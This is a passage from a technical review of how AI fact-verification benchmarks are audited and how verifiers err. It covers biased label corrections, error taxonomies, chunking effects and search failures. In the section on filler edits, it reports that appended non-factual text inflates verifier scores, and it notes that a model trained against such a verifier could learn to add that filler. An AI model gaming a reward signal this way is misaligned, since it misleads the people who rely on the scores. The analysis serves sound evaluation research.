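### Whether the corrections favour similar models

Four language models chose which labels the reviewers would reconsider. If a label was wrong but only MiniCheck contradicted it, the label stayed and counted against MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues saw part of this problem and left those four models out of the ranking "to avoid potential bias".

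Leaving the four flagging models out of the ranking doesn't remove an advantage that other language models share. The paper's appendix gives scores by source dataset, which appear to isolate the effect of the corrected labels. On the 11 datasets from LLM-AggreFact, the four flagging models gained between 7.6 and 8.8 points. o1, which stayed in the ranking, gained 8.1, and most of the other general models gained between 7.3 and 7.9. MiniCheck gained 5.1.

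The prompt also affects the gain. The 12 language models gained an average of 7.5 points from the corrections with the zero-shot prompt that the flagging models had used, but only 6.2 with a few-shot prompt. A model is more likely to give the same verdicts as the flagging models if it has the same instructions. The corrections may still be right, since a good verifier should gain when wrong labels are corrected, but the size of the gain depends partly on how closely a verifier resembles the ones that prompted the review.

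The effect is probably too small to explain o1's lead over MiniCheck, which is 4.2 points, or about 67 claims. Correcting a wrong label that MiniCheck contradicted and o1 did not adds one to MiniCheck's total and takes one from o1's, so about 34 such corrections would close the gap. If 3% of the roughly 1,050 labels that no flagging model contradicted were wrong, there would be about 31 wrong labels, and MiniCheck would have to be right and o1 wrong on nearly all of them. About 14 similar corrections would close the gap between MiniCheck and R1-Qwen, and about four would close the gap with R1-Llama, so those two places in the ranking are much less secure.

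Nahum and colleagues found a larger shift in the same direction. They compared nine models by ROC AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen consistent example a higher score than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. With the corrected labels, GPT-4 rose from 0.81 to 0.93 and from third place to first, and PaLM 2 rose from 0.81 to 0.91 and from sixth to third. A small trained model, DeBERTa-v3, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second to eighth. It was trained on other examples from the same four datasets, with uncorrected labels, so it had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

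GPT-4 and PaLM 2 formed the ensemble whose disagreements the experts reviewed, and both stayed in the ranking. The experts overturned only labels that the ensemble had contradicted, so the ensemble's accuracy could only rise. Its F1 went from 0.72 to 0.83. The F1 of GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were not in the ensemble, still rose by 0.10 and 0.11. This suggests that much of the improvement is real, although the exact ranks of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are harder to trust.

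### A benchmark that stays open to revision

ClearFacts is the result of a single round of correction. Huang and colleagues propose Audit-then-Score, a method in which every new verifier may challenge the labels. They used it to build DeepFact-Bench, a set of 944 claims from 20 long reports written by AI research assistants. The test set consists of 621 of the claims.

PhD students produced the first version of the test labels by checking reports on research questions they had written. Each student had published in the field as first author and chose the three reports, out of six, that they felt most confident about. To test the students' reliability, the team hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. Twenty-three were supported claims with a narrow scope and a clear citation. The other 120 were real sentences that the team had altered to introduce an error. For example, the team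 changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes in one report from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300.

Working alone, the experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they had to pass this check to receive full payment. Because 84% of the hidden claims were unsupported, the score mainly reflects how many planted errors the experts missed. It does not estimate their accuracy on ordinary claims, most of which are supported.

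Audit-then-Score then improves the labels in repeated rounds:

1. A verifier, called the challenger, checks every claim in the current version of the benchmark.
2. Where its verdict differs from the label, it submits the verdict with its evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor compares this with the reasoning recorded for the current label and accepts the change if the challenger's case is stronger.
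4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the challenger receives its score on that version.

The same experts served as auditors for three rounds, each with a stronger challenger. The first challenger was SmolAgents, a general-purpose search agent, and the other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the team's own verifier.

| Round | Challenger | Hidden claims judged correctly | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
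|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Building the benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work. The three audits took about a third of the experts' time on the test set and removed about three-quarters of their errors on the hidden claims. But the experts saw the same claims again in each round, and no comparison group reread them without a challenger's argument, so some of the improvement may come from rereading alone.

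Huang and colleagues also recorded who persuaded whom on the hidden claims. The totals match those of the first audit round, and the counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Expert alone | Challenger | Expert after the audit | Hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
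| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The experts changed their minds in 32 of the 40 cases where only the challenger was right, and in 4 of the 23 where only the expert was right. They were therefore fairly good at telling a sound argument from a bad one. After the audit, they were right more often than the challenger, which had judged 73% of the hidden claims correctly.

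The last row matters most for the design of audits. The expert and the challenger agreed on 80 claims, and both were wrong on 16 of them. An audit that checks only disagreements would miss these errors, although a stronger challenger later detected some of them. The rate in ordinary benchmarks is probably far lower than this one in five, since the team had planted errors in most of the hidden claims.

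### Keeping the benchmark up to date

Huang and colleagues tested two changes to the audits, one to reduce the experts' work and one to make the audits stricter. If the experts had reviewed a random three-quarters of the disagreements in each round, the final accuracy would have been 89.5% instead of 90.9%. If they had reviewed only a quarter, it would have been 76.2%. Requiring an AI agent to approve each change as a second auditor raised accuracy slightly in the second round and lowered it slightly in the third, because the rule blocked good revisions as well as bad ones.

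Huang and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with agents. Each of the three agents first checked the claims alone and then audited another agent's verdicts. In every pairing, the audit made the other agent's verdicts on the hidden claims more accurate. A weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as the reverse. They take this to mean that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill in judging it does. An agent auditor can make better use of the evidence two verifiers have found, but further progress needs a verifier that finds more evidence.

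Future versions of DeepFact-Bench will therefore rely mainly on agent auditors. An audit starts only if a new verifier beats the current labels on the hidden claims. Experts check the benchmark again once the accumulated changes exceed 5% of its verdicts, or about 31 claims in the test set, to guard against labels drifting towards the tendencies of the models that revise them. The rule for starting an audit is weak because the current labels are right on 130 of the 143 hidden claims, and a verifier could get 132 right by chance.

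A benchmark that changes also needs version numbers. Huang and colleagues keep a copy of each version and a list of the changes, and they ask anyone who reports a score to name the version. Two verifiers are comparable only if both are scored on the same labels, which a maintainer can ensure by saving each verifier's verdicts and scoring them again after an update. For example, a new verifier that scored 78% on ClearFacts would appear to beat MiniCheck's original 73.4%, but it would be three points behind MiniCheck's score on ClearFacts.

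### Re-audits that can only raise a score

Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on three older datasets and had people review the claims where it disagreed with the labels. They estimate that its real accuracy is 94.7% on SciFact and 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench, compared with 84.6% and 82.0% under the original labels. They conclude that many of the remaining disagreements come from the benchmarks rather than the verifier.

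This method can only raise the verifier's score or leave it unchanged. The reviewers looked only at claims where the verifier disagreed with the label, so the score rises if they overturn a label and stays the same if they uphold it. The score would fall only if they found a wrong label that the verifier had agreed with, and they did not review those claims.

Correcting only the labels that a verifier disagrees with can raise its score even if the verifier is useless. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 claims and 10% of its labels are wrong. A verifier that flips a coin will disagree with about 500 labels, of which about 50 are wrong. Correcting those 50 would raise its score from 50% to 55%. Its real accuracy would still be 50%, because it would also have agreed with about 50 wrong labels that nobody reviewed.

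The SciFact accuracy estimate of 94.7% also depends on how disputed labels are counted. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. Reviewers decided that in 12 of these cases the abstract supplied with the claim did not justify the label. For the other 17, experts compared the dataset's argument with the verifier's without knowing which was which. They preferred the dataset's in six cases and the verifier's in four, and could not decide on seven. The estimate credits the verifier with all of the 12 cases and 40% of the 17, applying that rate to the undecided cases too. If the verifier received credit for only the four cases in which experts preferred its argument, and not for the 12, its accuracy would be 86.7%.

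A poorly justified label does not prove that the opposite verdict is right. The label and the verifier's verdict were also sometimes based on different evidence. For example, one SciFact abstract supports the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. DeepFact-Eval searched more widely, found later studies that linked long-term use to a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, and rejected the claim. Its verdict may be more accurate medically, but the label is still correct because it records what the abstract supports.

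The figures for Factcheck-Bench are inconsistent. According to the appendix, the verifier disagreed with 36 of 200 labels, and 32 of those disagreements were probably due to faulty labels or unclear claims. Counting all 32 in the verifier's favour would give an accuracy of 98%, not the reported 93%. Some of them, such as the claim that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable" since the 1980s, should arguably count neither for nor against the verifier.

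The evidence on ExpertQA is stronger, but it also shows the gap in the method most clearly. The dataset's labels record whether experts thought a sentence was correct, and DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of 200. The reviewers set aside 14 of these 90 sentences as impossible to check. They drew a random sample of 30 from the other 76, and experts who saw neither the label nor the verdict agreed with the verifier on 28. If that rate holds for all 76, about 71 of the 200 labels are wrong. With so many errors, the 110 labels the verifier agreed with are unlikely to all be correct.

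The final step of Audit-then-Score has the same bias, because the challenger is scored after its successful challenges have changed the labels. DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in two of the three rounds, and most of the verifiers it was later compared with were never challengers. The hidden claims offer some protection, since no challenge can change their answers. According to Huang and colleagues, none of the other verifiers beat DeepFact-Eval on those claims either.

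### What a fair re-audit would add

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have known about this problem for decades. When they compared a new test with an older one that made mistakes, they often applied a third test to the patients on whom the two disagreed. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, explain that this practice, called discrepant resolution, always raises the new test's apparent accuracy, though the raised figure may still be closer to the truth than the original.

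The same reasoning gives a rule for fact verifiers. If the reviewers' decisions are right, the raised score is the better estimate as long as the labels the verifier agreed with include less than half as many errors as reviewers found among the labels it disagreed with. On SciFact, the re-audit found 19 wrong labels among DeepFact-Eval's disagreements, which raised its score from 84.6% to 94.7%. The higher score is therefore closer to the truth if fewer than ten of the 159 labels that DeepFact-Eval agreed with are wrong, but nobody has checked whether that is so.

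The remedy is to review some of the agreements too. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for companies that seek approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a design in which the best available test is applied to every disagreement and to a random sample of agreements. For a verifier that agrees with $A$ labels and disagrees with $D$, the corrected accuracy is

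$$\frac{A(1 - w) + D\,r}{A + D}$$

where $w$ is the share of sampled agreements in which the label is wrong, and $r$ is the share of disagreements in which the verifier is right. A review of disagreements alone assumes that $w$ is zero. If $w$ were 5% on SciFact, the estimate would fall from 94.7% to about 90%. With only 159 agreements, the experts could have read all of them.

Hawkins and colleagues give an invented medical example with 3,000 samples. Judged against the old test, the new test detects 90% of positive cases. Using a perfect third test to check 200 samples from each of the four combinations of old and new results gives a corrected detection rate of 95.6%. Resolving only the disagreements and trusting the agreements would have given 98.6%. The corrected estimate takes 800 checks and is as precise as one from about 1,450 checks on unsorted samples. Sampling the combinations separately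 also lets researchers correct both the true positive and true negative rates, which is useful for fact verifiers because "supported" and "unsupported" labels can have very different error rates.

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 articles, are more cautious than the FDA. They agree that researchers should generally avoid discrepant resolution, but they say more work is needed to find out whether sampling the agreements removes the bias. They probably differ because the FDA assumes the third test is a reference standard that everyone accepts, while the review considers third tests that make mistakes. People who judge claims also make mistakes, as the experts' low initial agreement in both label audits shows. Sampling agreements would remove the advantage that comes from choosing which claims to review, but the reviewers'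 own errors would remain.

When no reference standard exists, the FDA also recommends creating one independently of the new test's results. This is another reason to have reviewers work blind, as the experts did in the ExpertQA re-audit.

If the aim is only to rank two verifiers, reviewers can read just the claims on which the two disagree, because a claim on which they agree adds equally to both scores, whatever the right answer is. This selection favours neither verifier, and the reviewers can work without seeing the labels or knowing which verifier gave which verdict. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagree on about 234 of the claims in ClearFacts. At four minutes per claim, two reviewers who each read all of them would need about 31 hours in total.

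## Sorting genuine mistakes by cause

Once an audit has separated out the wrong labels and the ambiguous claims, the remaining disagreements are the verifier's mistakes. Developers usually look for the causes by reading the errors and sorting them into types. They can also compare error rates between groups of claims, such as those that copy the source and those that paraphrase it. This works even if the verifier gives no reasons. In most of this research, the verifier is given its evidence, so a failed search can't explain the errors.

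### Building and checking a taxonomy

Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) built the taxonomy in *AttributionBench* from 321 mistakes by GPT-3.5, which had written out its reasoning before each verdict. They took up to 50 errors from each of seven datasets. From each of the four datasets with the most errors, they took 25 claims that the model had wrongly accepted and 25 that it had wrongly rejected.

Equal numbers ensure that the rarer kind of mistake gets enough attention, but they distort the totals. In HAGRID, one of those four datasets, the published rates imply about 214 wrong acceptances and 55 wrong rejections, so a wrong rejection was about four times as likely to enter the sample. To estimate how common a type of error is overall, researchers have to weight each group by its real size:

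$$p = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\, p_g$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of errors in group $g$, $N$ is the total number of errors, and $p_g$ is the share of that group's sampled errors that belong to the type. Li and colleagues' published percentages match unweighted counts out of 321.

Coders then read each claim with its evidence and the model's rationale, and note what went wrong. They merge similar notes into a few types and write down how to tell the types apart. Many errors have more than one plausible cause, so coders also need a rule for choosing one, such as recording the earliest faulty step in the rationale.

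At least two people should sort the same errors separately. Raw agreement looks better than it is when one type is very common, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of errors that both coders put in the same type, and $p_e$ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each type occurs. With the four types that Seo and colleagues use, chance agreement would be about 37%. Two coders who agreed on 75% of the errors would have a kappa of about 0.60.

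Neither Seo and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report how well their coders agreed on causes. This matters because coders can disagree about the cause of a mistake, as they might in one published example about the claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the evidence, Ireland will by 2026 have been absent from the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". GPT-3.5 rejected the claim, writing that Ireland had been absent since 1994. Li and colleagues classified this as a problem with the label because they thought the evidence could not support the claim. But 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so a second coder might well have called it a mistake in arithmetic.

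### The 68 confirmed errors

Seo and colleagues sorted the 68 model errors from their audit into four types. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a fine detail of the claim | 47.1% (32) | The claim calls a racing team's co-founder the "youngest son" of Romulus Kolles. GPT-4o confirmed only that he is a son, and accepted it. |
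| Misread the evidence | 36.8% (25) | A photographer creeps up on a lion, which the article calls "the hunter". The claim is that his camera alerted the lion to "the hunter's presence". o3-mini took the hunter to be the photographer. |
| Over-generalised | 8.8% (6) | The transcript of a council meeting records that a motion carried. o3-mini accepted the claim that the vote was unanimous. |
| Made an error with numbers | 7.3% (5) | In a malaria trial, 5 of 14 vaccinated people and all 6 others fell ill. The claim correctly gives the difference in infection rates as 0.643. GPT-4o counted 13 vaccinated people, got 0.615 and rejected it. |

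Three LLM judges had approved the rationale for each of these errors. One judge was meant to check that the verifier had covered every part of the claim, but it passed all 32 rationales that missed a detail. In the lion example, o3-mini noted that the article called the animal "the hunter", then used the term to mean the photographer a few lines later. The judges for coherence and sound reasoning still approved this rationale.

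Cruder mistakes are probably missing from the table for the same reason. A judge was likely to reject a rationale that skipped half of a claim or openly contradicted itself, and nobody sorted the roughly 350 rejected cases by cause. The shares therefore apply to mistakes that look convincing, and a developer reading a verifier's unfiltered errors should expect a different mix.

The sample is also small, so the largest share has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and the lead of missed details over misread evidence, 32 errors to 25, could be due to chance. The share of number errors also depends heavily on the material. A set with more financial tables would produce more of them.

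### How the earlier analyses compare

Li and colleagues attribute 66.0% of GPT-3.5's errors to what they call insensitivity to fine-grained information. This category is broader than missed details, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 47.1% for that cause. It also includes wrong inferences. For example, GPT-3.5 read that a party leader had fallen out of favour with the regime and accepted the claim that he became a traitor. Seo and colleagues would probably have classed this error as misreading or over-generalising.

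A further 26.8% of the errors in AttributionBench came from ambiguous references, missing information or faulty labels, which Seo and colleagues had removed before sorting. Fine-grained errors make up 90% of the rest. The comparable figure for Seo and colleagues is 93%, the sum of their first three types. In both studies, then, most genuine errors are failures to match the details or meaning of a claim against the evidence, and few come from calculation. The comparison is only approximate, because AttributionBench's fine-grained category also includes overlooked numbers and dates.

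Li and colleagues also separated the fine-grained errors into wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. When GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted a claim, it had missed a detail of the claim in 43% of cases and drawn a false inference in 41%. When it wrongly rejected one, it had misread or overlooked something in the evidence in about 46% of cases and had failed to summarise or infer in 39%. Telling the model to check every detail might reduce wrong acceptances but could easily increase wrong rejections.

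The likely reason for the 26.8% is that annotators had often seen the whole web page and the earlier sentences of the answer, while the model received only an extract. In one example, the evidence reports that "Pickler" and her partner won a dancing contest, and the claim names Kellie Pickler. The annotator rejected the claim because the surname alone was ambiguous, but GPT-3.5 accepted it. ExpertQA is one of the seven datasets, so this supports the suspicion that its annotators had information that verifiers are not given.

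Li and colleagues added the user's question and the full answer to the prompt. GPT-3.5 did no better, and it sometimes rejected a supported claim because the claim did not answer the question. The researchers did not add the rest of the web page, so the test does not show whether missing evidence caused the errors.

An older analysis found a different mix of causes. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) attributes 30.6% of GPT-4's errors to fine details, 22.2% to misunderstanding the task or the meaning of the verdicts, and 13.9% to symbols and numerical comparisons, such as treating "approximately equal" as "equal". These percentages could come from as few as 36 errors. Later analyses found few errors caused by misunderstanding the task, but the 2023 study used three verdicts, which gives a model more ways to misunderstand it.

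### What benchmark claims demand

The errors that a verifier makes depend on what the claims require. Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch examined this in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* by collecting the reasoning of GPT-4o-mini on 30,400 claims from the development set of LLM-AggreFact. They dropped the 21% of claims on which the model's verdict differed from the label, which left 24,100 pieces of reasoning, or traces. After reading 1,000 of them, drawn from every dataset, they described six patterns:

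- finding text that directly supports or contradicts the claim;
- judging what the text implies without stating it;
- noticing that the evidence does not mention something;
- combining several points from different places;
- comparing the scope of the claim with the scope of the evidence;
- checking a series of steps one by one.

Direct matching is by far the most common. The paper gives a count of 27,988 for it, but there are only 24,100 traces, so either some traces were counted more than once or the figure is wrong. The paper also doesn't explain how it got counts for all the traces after hand-coding 1,000 of them. The ranking is probably sound, but the exact share of claims that need only matching is unknown.

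The datasets differ a lot, partly because of how they were built. About half of the claims in AggreFact-CNN require combining information, which is unsurprising because each claim is a whole summary. Less than 1% of claims in AggreFact-CNN require noticing that something is absent, compared with more than 70% in FactCheck-GPT. Much of that gap must come from the labels, since unsupported claims are rare in AggreFact-CNN but the majority in FactCheck-GPT. Step-by-step checking is rare in every dataset, and its highest share is about 0.9%, in RAGTruth.

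Two features of the method probably make the benchmark look easier than it is. First, Rao and Callison-Burch dropped the claims on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the annotators, and these are likely to include many of the hardest. Second, a trace records how one model reached its verdict, and a model can take a shortcut on a claim that needs more thought. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that another model's traces might emphasise other patterns.

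Even so, a verifier that mainly matches text can score well on such claims and fail on simple claims of another kind. Given a document stating that water boils at 212°F, the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C. A much smaller verifier that writes out its reasoning accepted the claim, although it first equated 100°C with 100°F before converting the figure correctly.

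### Different mistakes on different material

That smaller verifier is ClaimTrace, a one-billion-parameter model that Rao and Callison-Burch trained on the traces. They sorted its errors into five types: mistaking shared wording for support, failing to combine evidence from several sentences, confusing negations or dates, demanding explicit evidence for every part of a claim (over-caution), and inventing a justification. For mathematical claims, they added a category for arithmetic mistakes.

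| Material | Most common error | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| General claims (LLM-AggreFact) | Shared wording, 5.3% of all claims | Failure to combine evidence, 4.6% of all claims |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | Over-caution, 41.4% of errors | Negation or dates, 32.8% of errors |
| Mathematical claims (from school word problems) | Arithmetic, 43.2% of errors | Over-caution, 25.0% of errors |

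The first row counts errors as a share of all claims and the other two as a share of errors, so the percentages can't be compared down a column, but the order within each row is still informative. In one of the scientific examples, ClaimTrace rejected a supported claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the evidence did not mention the number of genomes. Tuning ClaimTrace on news summaries, where it accepted familiar wording too readily, would have made this kind of mistake more likely.

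The profiles may not apply well to other verifiers. ClaimTrace is tiny, and Rao and Callison-Burch compressed it further by storing its parameters at low precision, so its poor arithmetic is to be expected. Its over-caution on scientific claims may not carry over either, since o1 got only about five of the 89 SciFact claims in ClearFacts wrong. The percentages in the last two rows could also come from as few as 58 and 44 errors. The finding that a verifier's typical mistake changes with the material is more likely than any particular row to hold for larger models.

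### Shared wording

Sorting by hand depends on the rationale, which may not reveal what actually produced the verdict. Godbole and Jia tested the role of shared wording without any rationales. For each claim $c$ and document $d$, they measured the share of the claim's pairs of neighbouring words that also occur in the document, a score called ROUGE-2 precision:

$$R(d, c) = \frac{\text{word pairs of } c \text{ that occur in } d}{\text{word pairs in } c}$$

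Of the 14 word pairs in the unsupported sentence about the lion, 10 (71%) also occur in the matching sentence of the article. The supported claim "Water boils at 100°C" has three word pairs, and only "water boils" (33%) occurs in its document. A verifier that relied on this overlap would accept the sentence about the lion and reject the claim about water.

Godbole and Jia divided each task's claims into five groups by their overlap with the source and compared the five verifiers' true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) across the groups. TNR was lowest where overlap was high. In summaries and long answers, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the source. TPR was lowest where overlap was low, so the verifiers often rejected supported claims that paraphrased heavily. This penalises a language model for using its own words, as a good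 summary usually should.

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone. They called a claim easy if the network's prediction was confident and correct, and hard if it was confident and wrong. All six scoring methods they tested, including a small MiniCheck model and a prompted GPT-4o-mini, did worse on the hard claims.

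Neither comparison proves that verifiers use wording as a shortcut. An unsupported claim with high overlap often differs from the source by a single word, which any reader could miss. The hard group in the other study will also contain mislabelled claims, because a wrong label makes a correct prediction look like a confident mistake. Researchers have to change a claim's wording without changing its meaning to rule out these explanations.

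### Edits that move the score

Ramprasad and Wallace tested verifiers on summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with their source and then minimally corrected. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify or reword the summaries without changing the meaning. A good verifier should give the corrected version a higher score, while its score should barely change when only the wording does.

QuestEval, an older method that generates and answers questions, scored corrected summaries hardly any higher than the originals. Four of the six methods, including MiniCheck, gave inconsistent summaries much higher scores when the researchers merely appended a random sentence from the source. The increase was often as large as for a real correction, although the original error was still there. MiniCheck also tended to lower its score when a rewording introduced a negation, as when "mistakenly believed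 their ACT test was on a certain day" became "did not realize" that it was not on that day.

They then tried adding text with no factual content. In some tests they ended a summary with "The document discusses", a fragment typical of high-scoring summaries, and in others they added a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. These additions raised the scores of the four affected methods by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, about as much as a factual correction did. In one example, the AlignScore verifier's score for a claim about the release date of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76, above the usual threshold of 0.5. MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the threshold.

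Ramprasad and Wallace picked these two examples for effect, and they report changes in scores, not how many verdicts flipped. An average rise of 0.10 is unlikely to change the verdict on a claim that scores 0.1 or 0.9. The experiment is still better evidence about causes than the overlap comparison, because it changed only the filler. A language model rewarded by such a verifier during training could learn to add the filler.

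GPT-4o-mini hardly reacted to the filler, but its scores depended partly on memorised facts. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia passages, some altered to include false facts, and had it score two summaries of each, only one of which matched the passage. With genuine passages, it scored the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases. This rose to 3.1% with altered passages, where the unsupported summary was the one that was true in the real world, and the gap between the two summaries' scores shrank. Reliance on memorised facts would matter most for fiction, recent changes and documents that are themselves wrong.

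### Long documents in pieces

Some verifiers can process only a few hundred words at once, so the system splits a long document into chunks and accepts a claim if any chunk supports it. To measure the effect of splitting, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B twice on documents of more than 500 words, once with the full text and once with chunks of about 500 words. The model and the claims were the same in both runs, so any difference in the results comes from the splitting.

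| Dataset | TPR: full text → chunks | TNR: full text → chunks | Balanced accuracy: full text → chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wice | 84.4% → 63.3% | 86.5% → 90.6% | 85.5% → 76.9% |
| RAGTruth (Yelp) | 80.9% → 71.5% | 82.7% → 85.9% | 81.8% → 78.7% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 91.6% → 83.8% | 52.5% → 60.2% | 72.1% → 72.0% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 92.3% → 83.0% | 24.4% → 37.8% | 58.4% → 60.4% |

With more chunks, the verifier accepted about six percentage points fewer claims on average, even though each extra chunk gives a claim another chance to pass. On Wice it went from rejecting about one in six supported claims to rejecting more than one in three. On AggreFact-CNN the extra strictness helped slightly, because the verifier had been accepting nearly every claim.

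The likely reason is that some claims draw on distant parts of a document, so that no single chunk supports the whole claim. Godbole and Jia checked this by calculating how much word overlap a claim loses when the document is in pieces:

$$R(d, c) - \max_k R(d^{(k)}, c)$$

where $d^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th chunk. A positive value means that the claim shares words with more than one chunk. For these claims, splitting turned more than 10% of the verdicts from "supported" to "unsupported" in 8 of 11 datasets, while changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. When the value was zero, fewer than 10% of verdicts changed in 9 of the 11.

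Chunking also affects comparisons between language models. For the model whose interview summaries were the earlier example, chunking raised Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's estimate of the share of unsupported sentences from 15.7% to 21.3%. Anyone comparing two published error rates therefore needs to know whether the verifier was given whole documents or chunks, even if both rates come from the same verifier.

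### Claims that need several pieces of evidence

A verifier that reads the whole document can still fail to connect information from different parts of it. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck performed much worse than larger models on Hover's multi-hop claims and on CoverBench.

The two published sets of scores for this comparison disagree. In the main text, o1 with a few-shot prompt scores 75.1 on CoverBench and 85.3 on Hover, and MiniCheck scores 59.3 and 74.9. In the appendix's breakdown by dataset, o1 scores 78.5 and 87.9, and MiniCheck scores 60.0 and 76.8. When weighted by the number of claims, the appendix scores average to the overall results on ClearFacts, 88.7 for o1 and 81.2 for MiniCheck, but the main-text scores average only about 84 and 78. The appendix is therefore the better source, and the macro F1 scores below come from it.

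| Verifier | 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets (about 980 claims) | Hover (281 claims) | CoverBench (238 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 86.7 | 76.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 63.7 | 67.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, few-shot | 76.1 | 70.7 | 63.7 |
| o1, zero-shot | 85.4 | 84.6 | 81.9 |
| o1, few-shot | 90.9 | 87.9 | 78.5 |

On the LLM-AggreFact claims, MiniCheck scores slightly higher than zero-shot o1. It trails by 8 points on Hover and 22 on CoverBench, and these two datasets account for nearly all of o1's overall lead. They account for about 60% of the gap with few-shot o1, although they contain only a third of the claims. This fits the analysis by Rao and Callison-Burch, since a benchmark made up mostly of matching tasks reveals little of a larger model's advantage.

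Size may matter more than training here, though Seo and colleagues describe the gap as a weakness of small trained verifiers. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size, does no better than MiniCheck on CoverBench with a zero-shot prompt and clearly worse on Hover. The type of training data also matters, because adding multi-hop examples improved a small verifier on both datasets.

CoverBench is a poor measure of multi-hop reasoning alone. Its claims come from nine sources and involve financial tables and structured data, so a verifier can also fail by misreading a table or miscalculating a figure. Hover isolates multi-hop reasoning better, and on it MiniCheck scores 8 to 11 points below o1, depending on o1's prompt. That gap is still large for anyone checking claims that combine facts from several documents, and it would be hard to predict from LLM-AggreFact scores.

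## Separating failures of search from failures of judgement

Most of the verifiers in the previous section were given their evidence. A verifier that has to search for evidence can also fail to find it, and the verdict alone doesn't show which step went wrong. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* gives the example of the claim that the Arctic is warming twice as fast as the global average. Supporting this claim takes two Wikipedia passages, but the system found only one and answered that there was not enough information. This answer counts as an error, but it was a fair reading of the one passage, and only a better search would have fixed it.

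### Four diagnostic tests

| Test | If accuracy rises | If accuracy stays the same or falls |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the retrieved evidence with the correct evidence | The search was missing evidence that the verifier could use | The verifier misjudges good evidence, or the labels are wrong |
| Remove the evidence and show only the claim | The retrieved evidence was misleading or irrelevant | If it stays the same, the evidence adds little to what the model remembers or can guess from the wording. If it falls, the verifier was using the evidence |
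| Supply the whole source | The search had missed relevant passages | The verifier misjudges the evidence, or it struggles with long texts |

The fourth test is to read the trace (the searches, the passages found and the rationale) and look for the first step that went wrong. This test leaves the system unchanged, so it can also reveal correct verdicts that rest on bad reasoning.

The first test splits the error rate in two. If $A_r$ is the accuracy with retrieved evidence and $A_c$ the accuracy with correct evidence, then

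$$1 - A_r = (A_c - A_r) + (1 - A_c)$$

The first term is the loss from search. The second contains the verifier's misjudgements, wrong labels and ambiguous claims. The test works only if annotators have marked the correct evidence, which they rarely do for claims taken from a model's free text. Some claims have no such evidence to mark. For example, if a reviewer writes that a paper reports no ablation study (a test that removes parts of a system one at a time), no passage supports the claim, so a verifier has to read the whole paper to check it.

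### Correct evidence, retrieved evidence and none

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues) compares nine systems, ranging from random guessing to the top two entries in a 2025 fact-checking contest. It uses four datasets: AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateFEVER, which pairs claims about the climate with Wikipedia, and ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with a collection of 394,269 scientific abstracts. The datasets have three or four verdicts, so the scores are lower than they would be with two.

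Giving two Llama 3.1 models the correct evidence raised their accuracy by 14 to 22 points. In the table below, the last column for Llama adds these gains to the published scores with retrieved evidence. The sums are approximate because the paper seems to use slightly different keyword searches for the two sets of figures.

| Model and dataset | Claim only | Retrieved evidence | Correct evidence |
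|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, AVeriTeC | 64.0% | 70.8% | about 85% |
| Llama 70B, SciFact | 47.0% | 47.3% | about 65% |
| Llama 70B, ClimateFEVER | 24.0% | 44.2% | about 66% |
| Llama 70B, ClimateCheck | 53.9% | 34.5% | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, AVeriTeC (63 claims) | 81.0% | 38.1% | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ClimateCheck (55 claims) | 69.1% | 60.0% | 70.9% |

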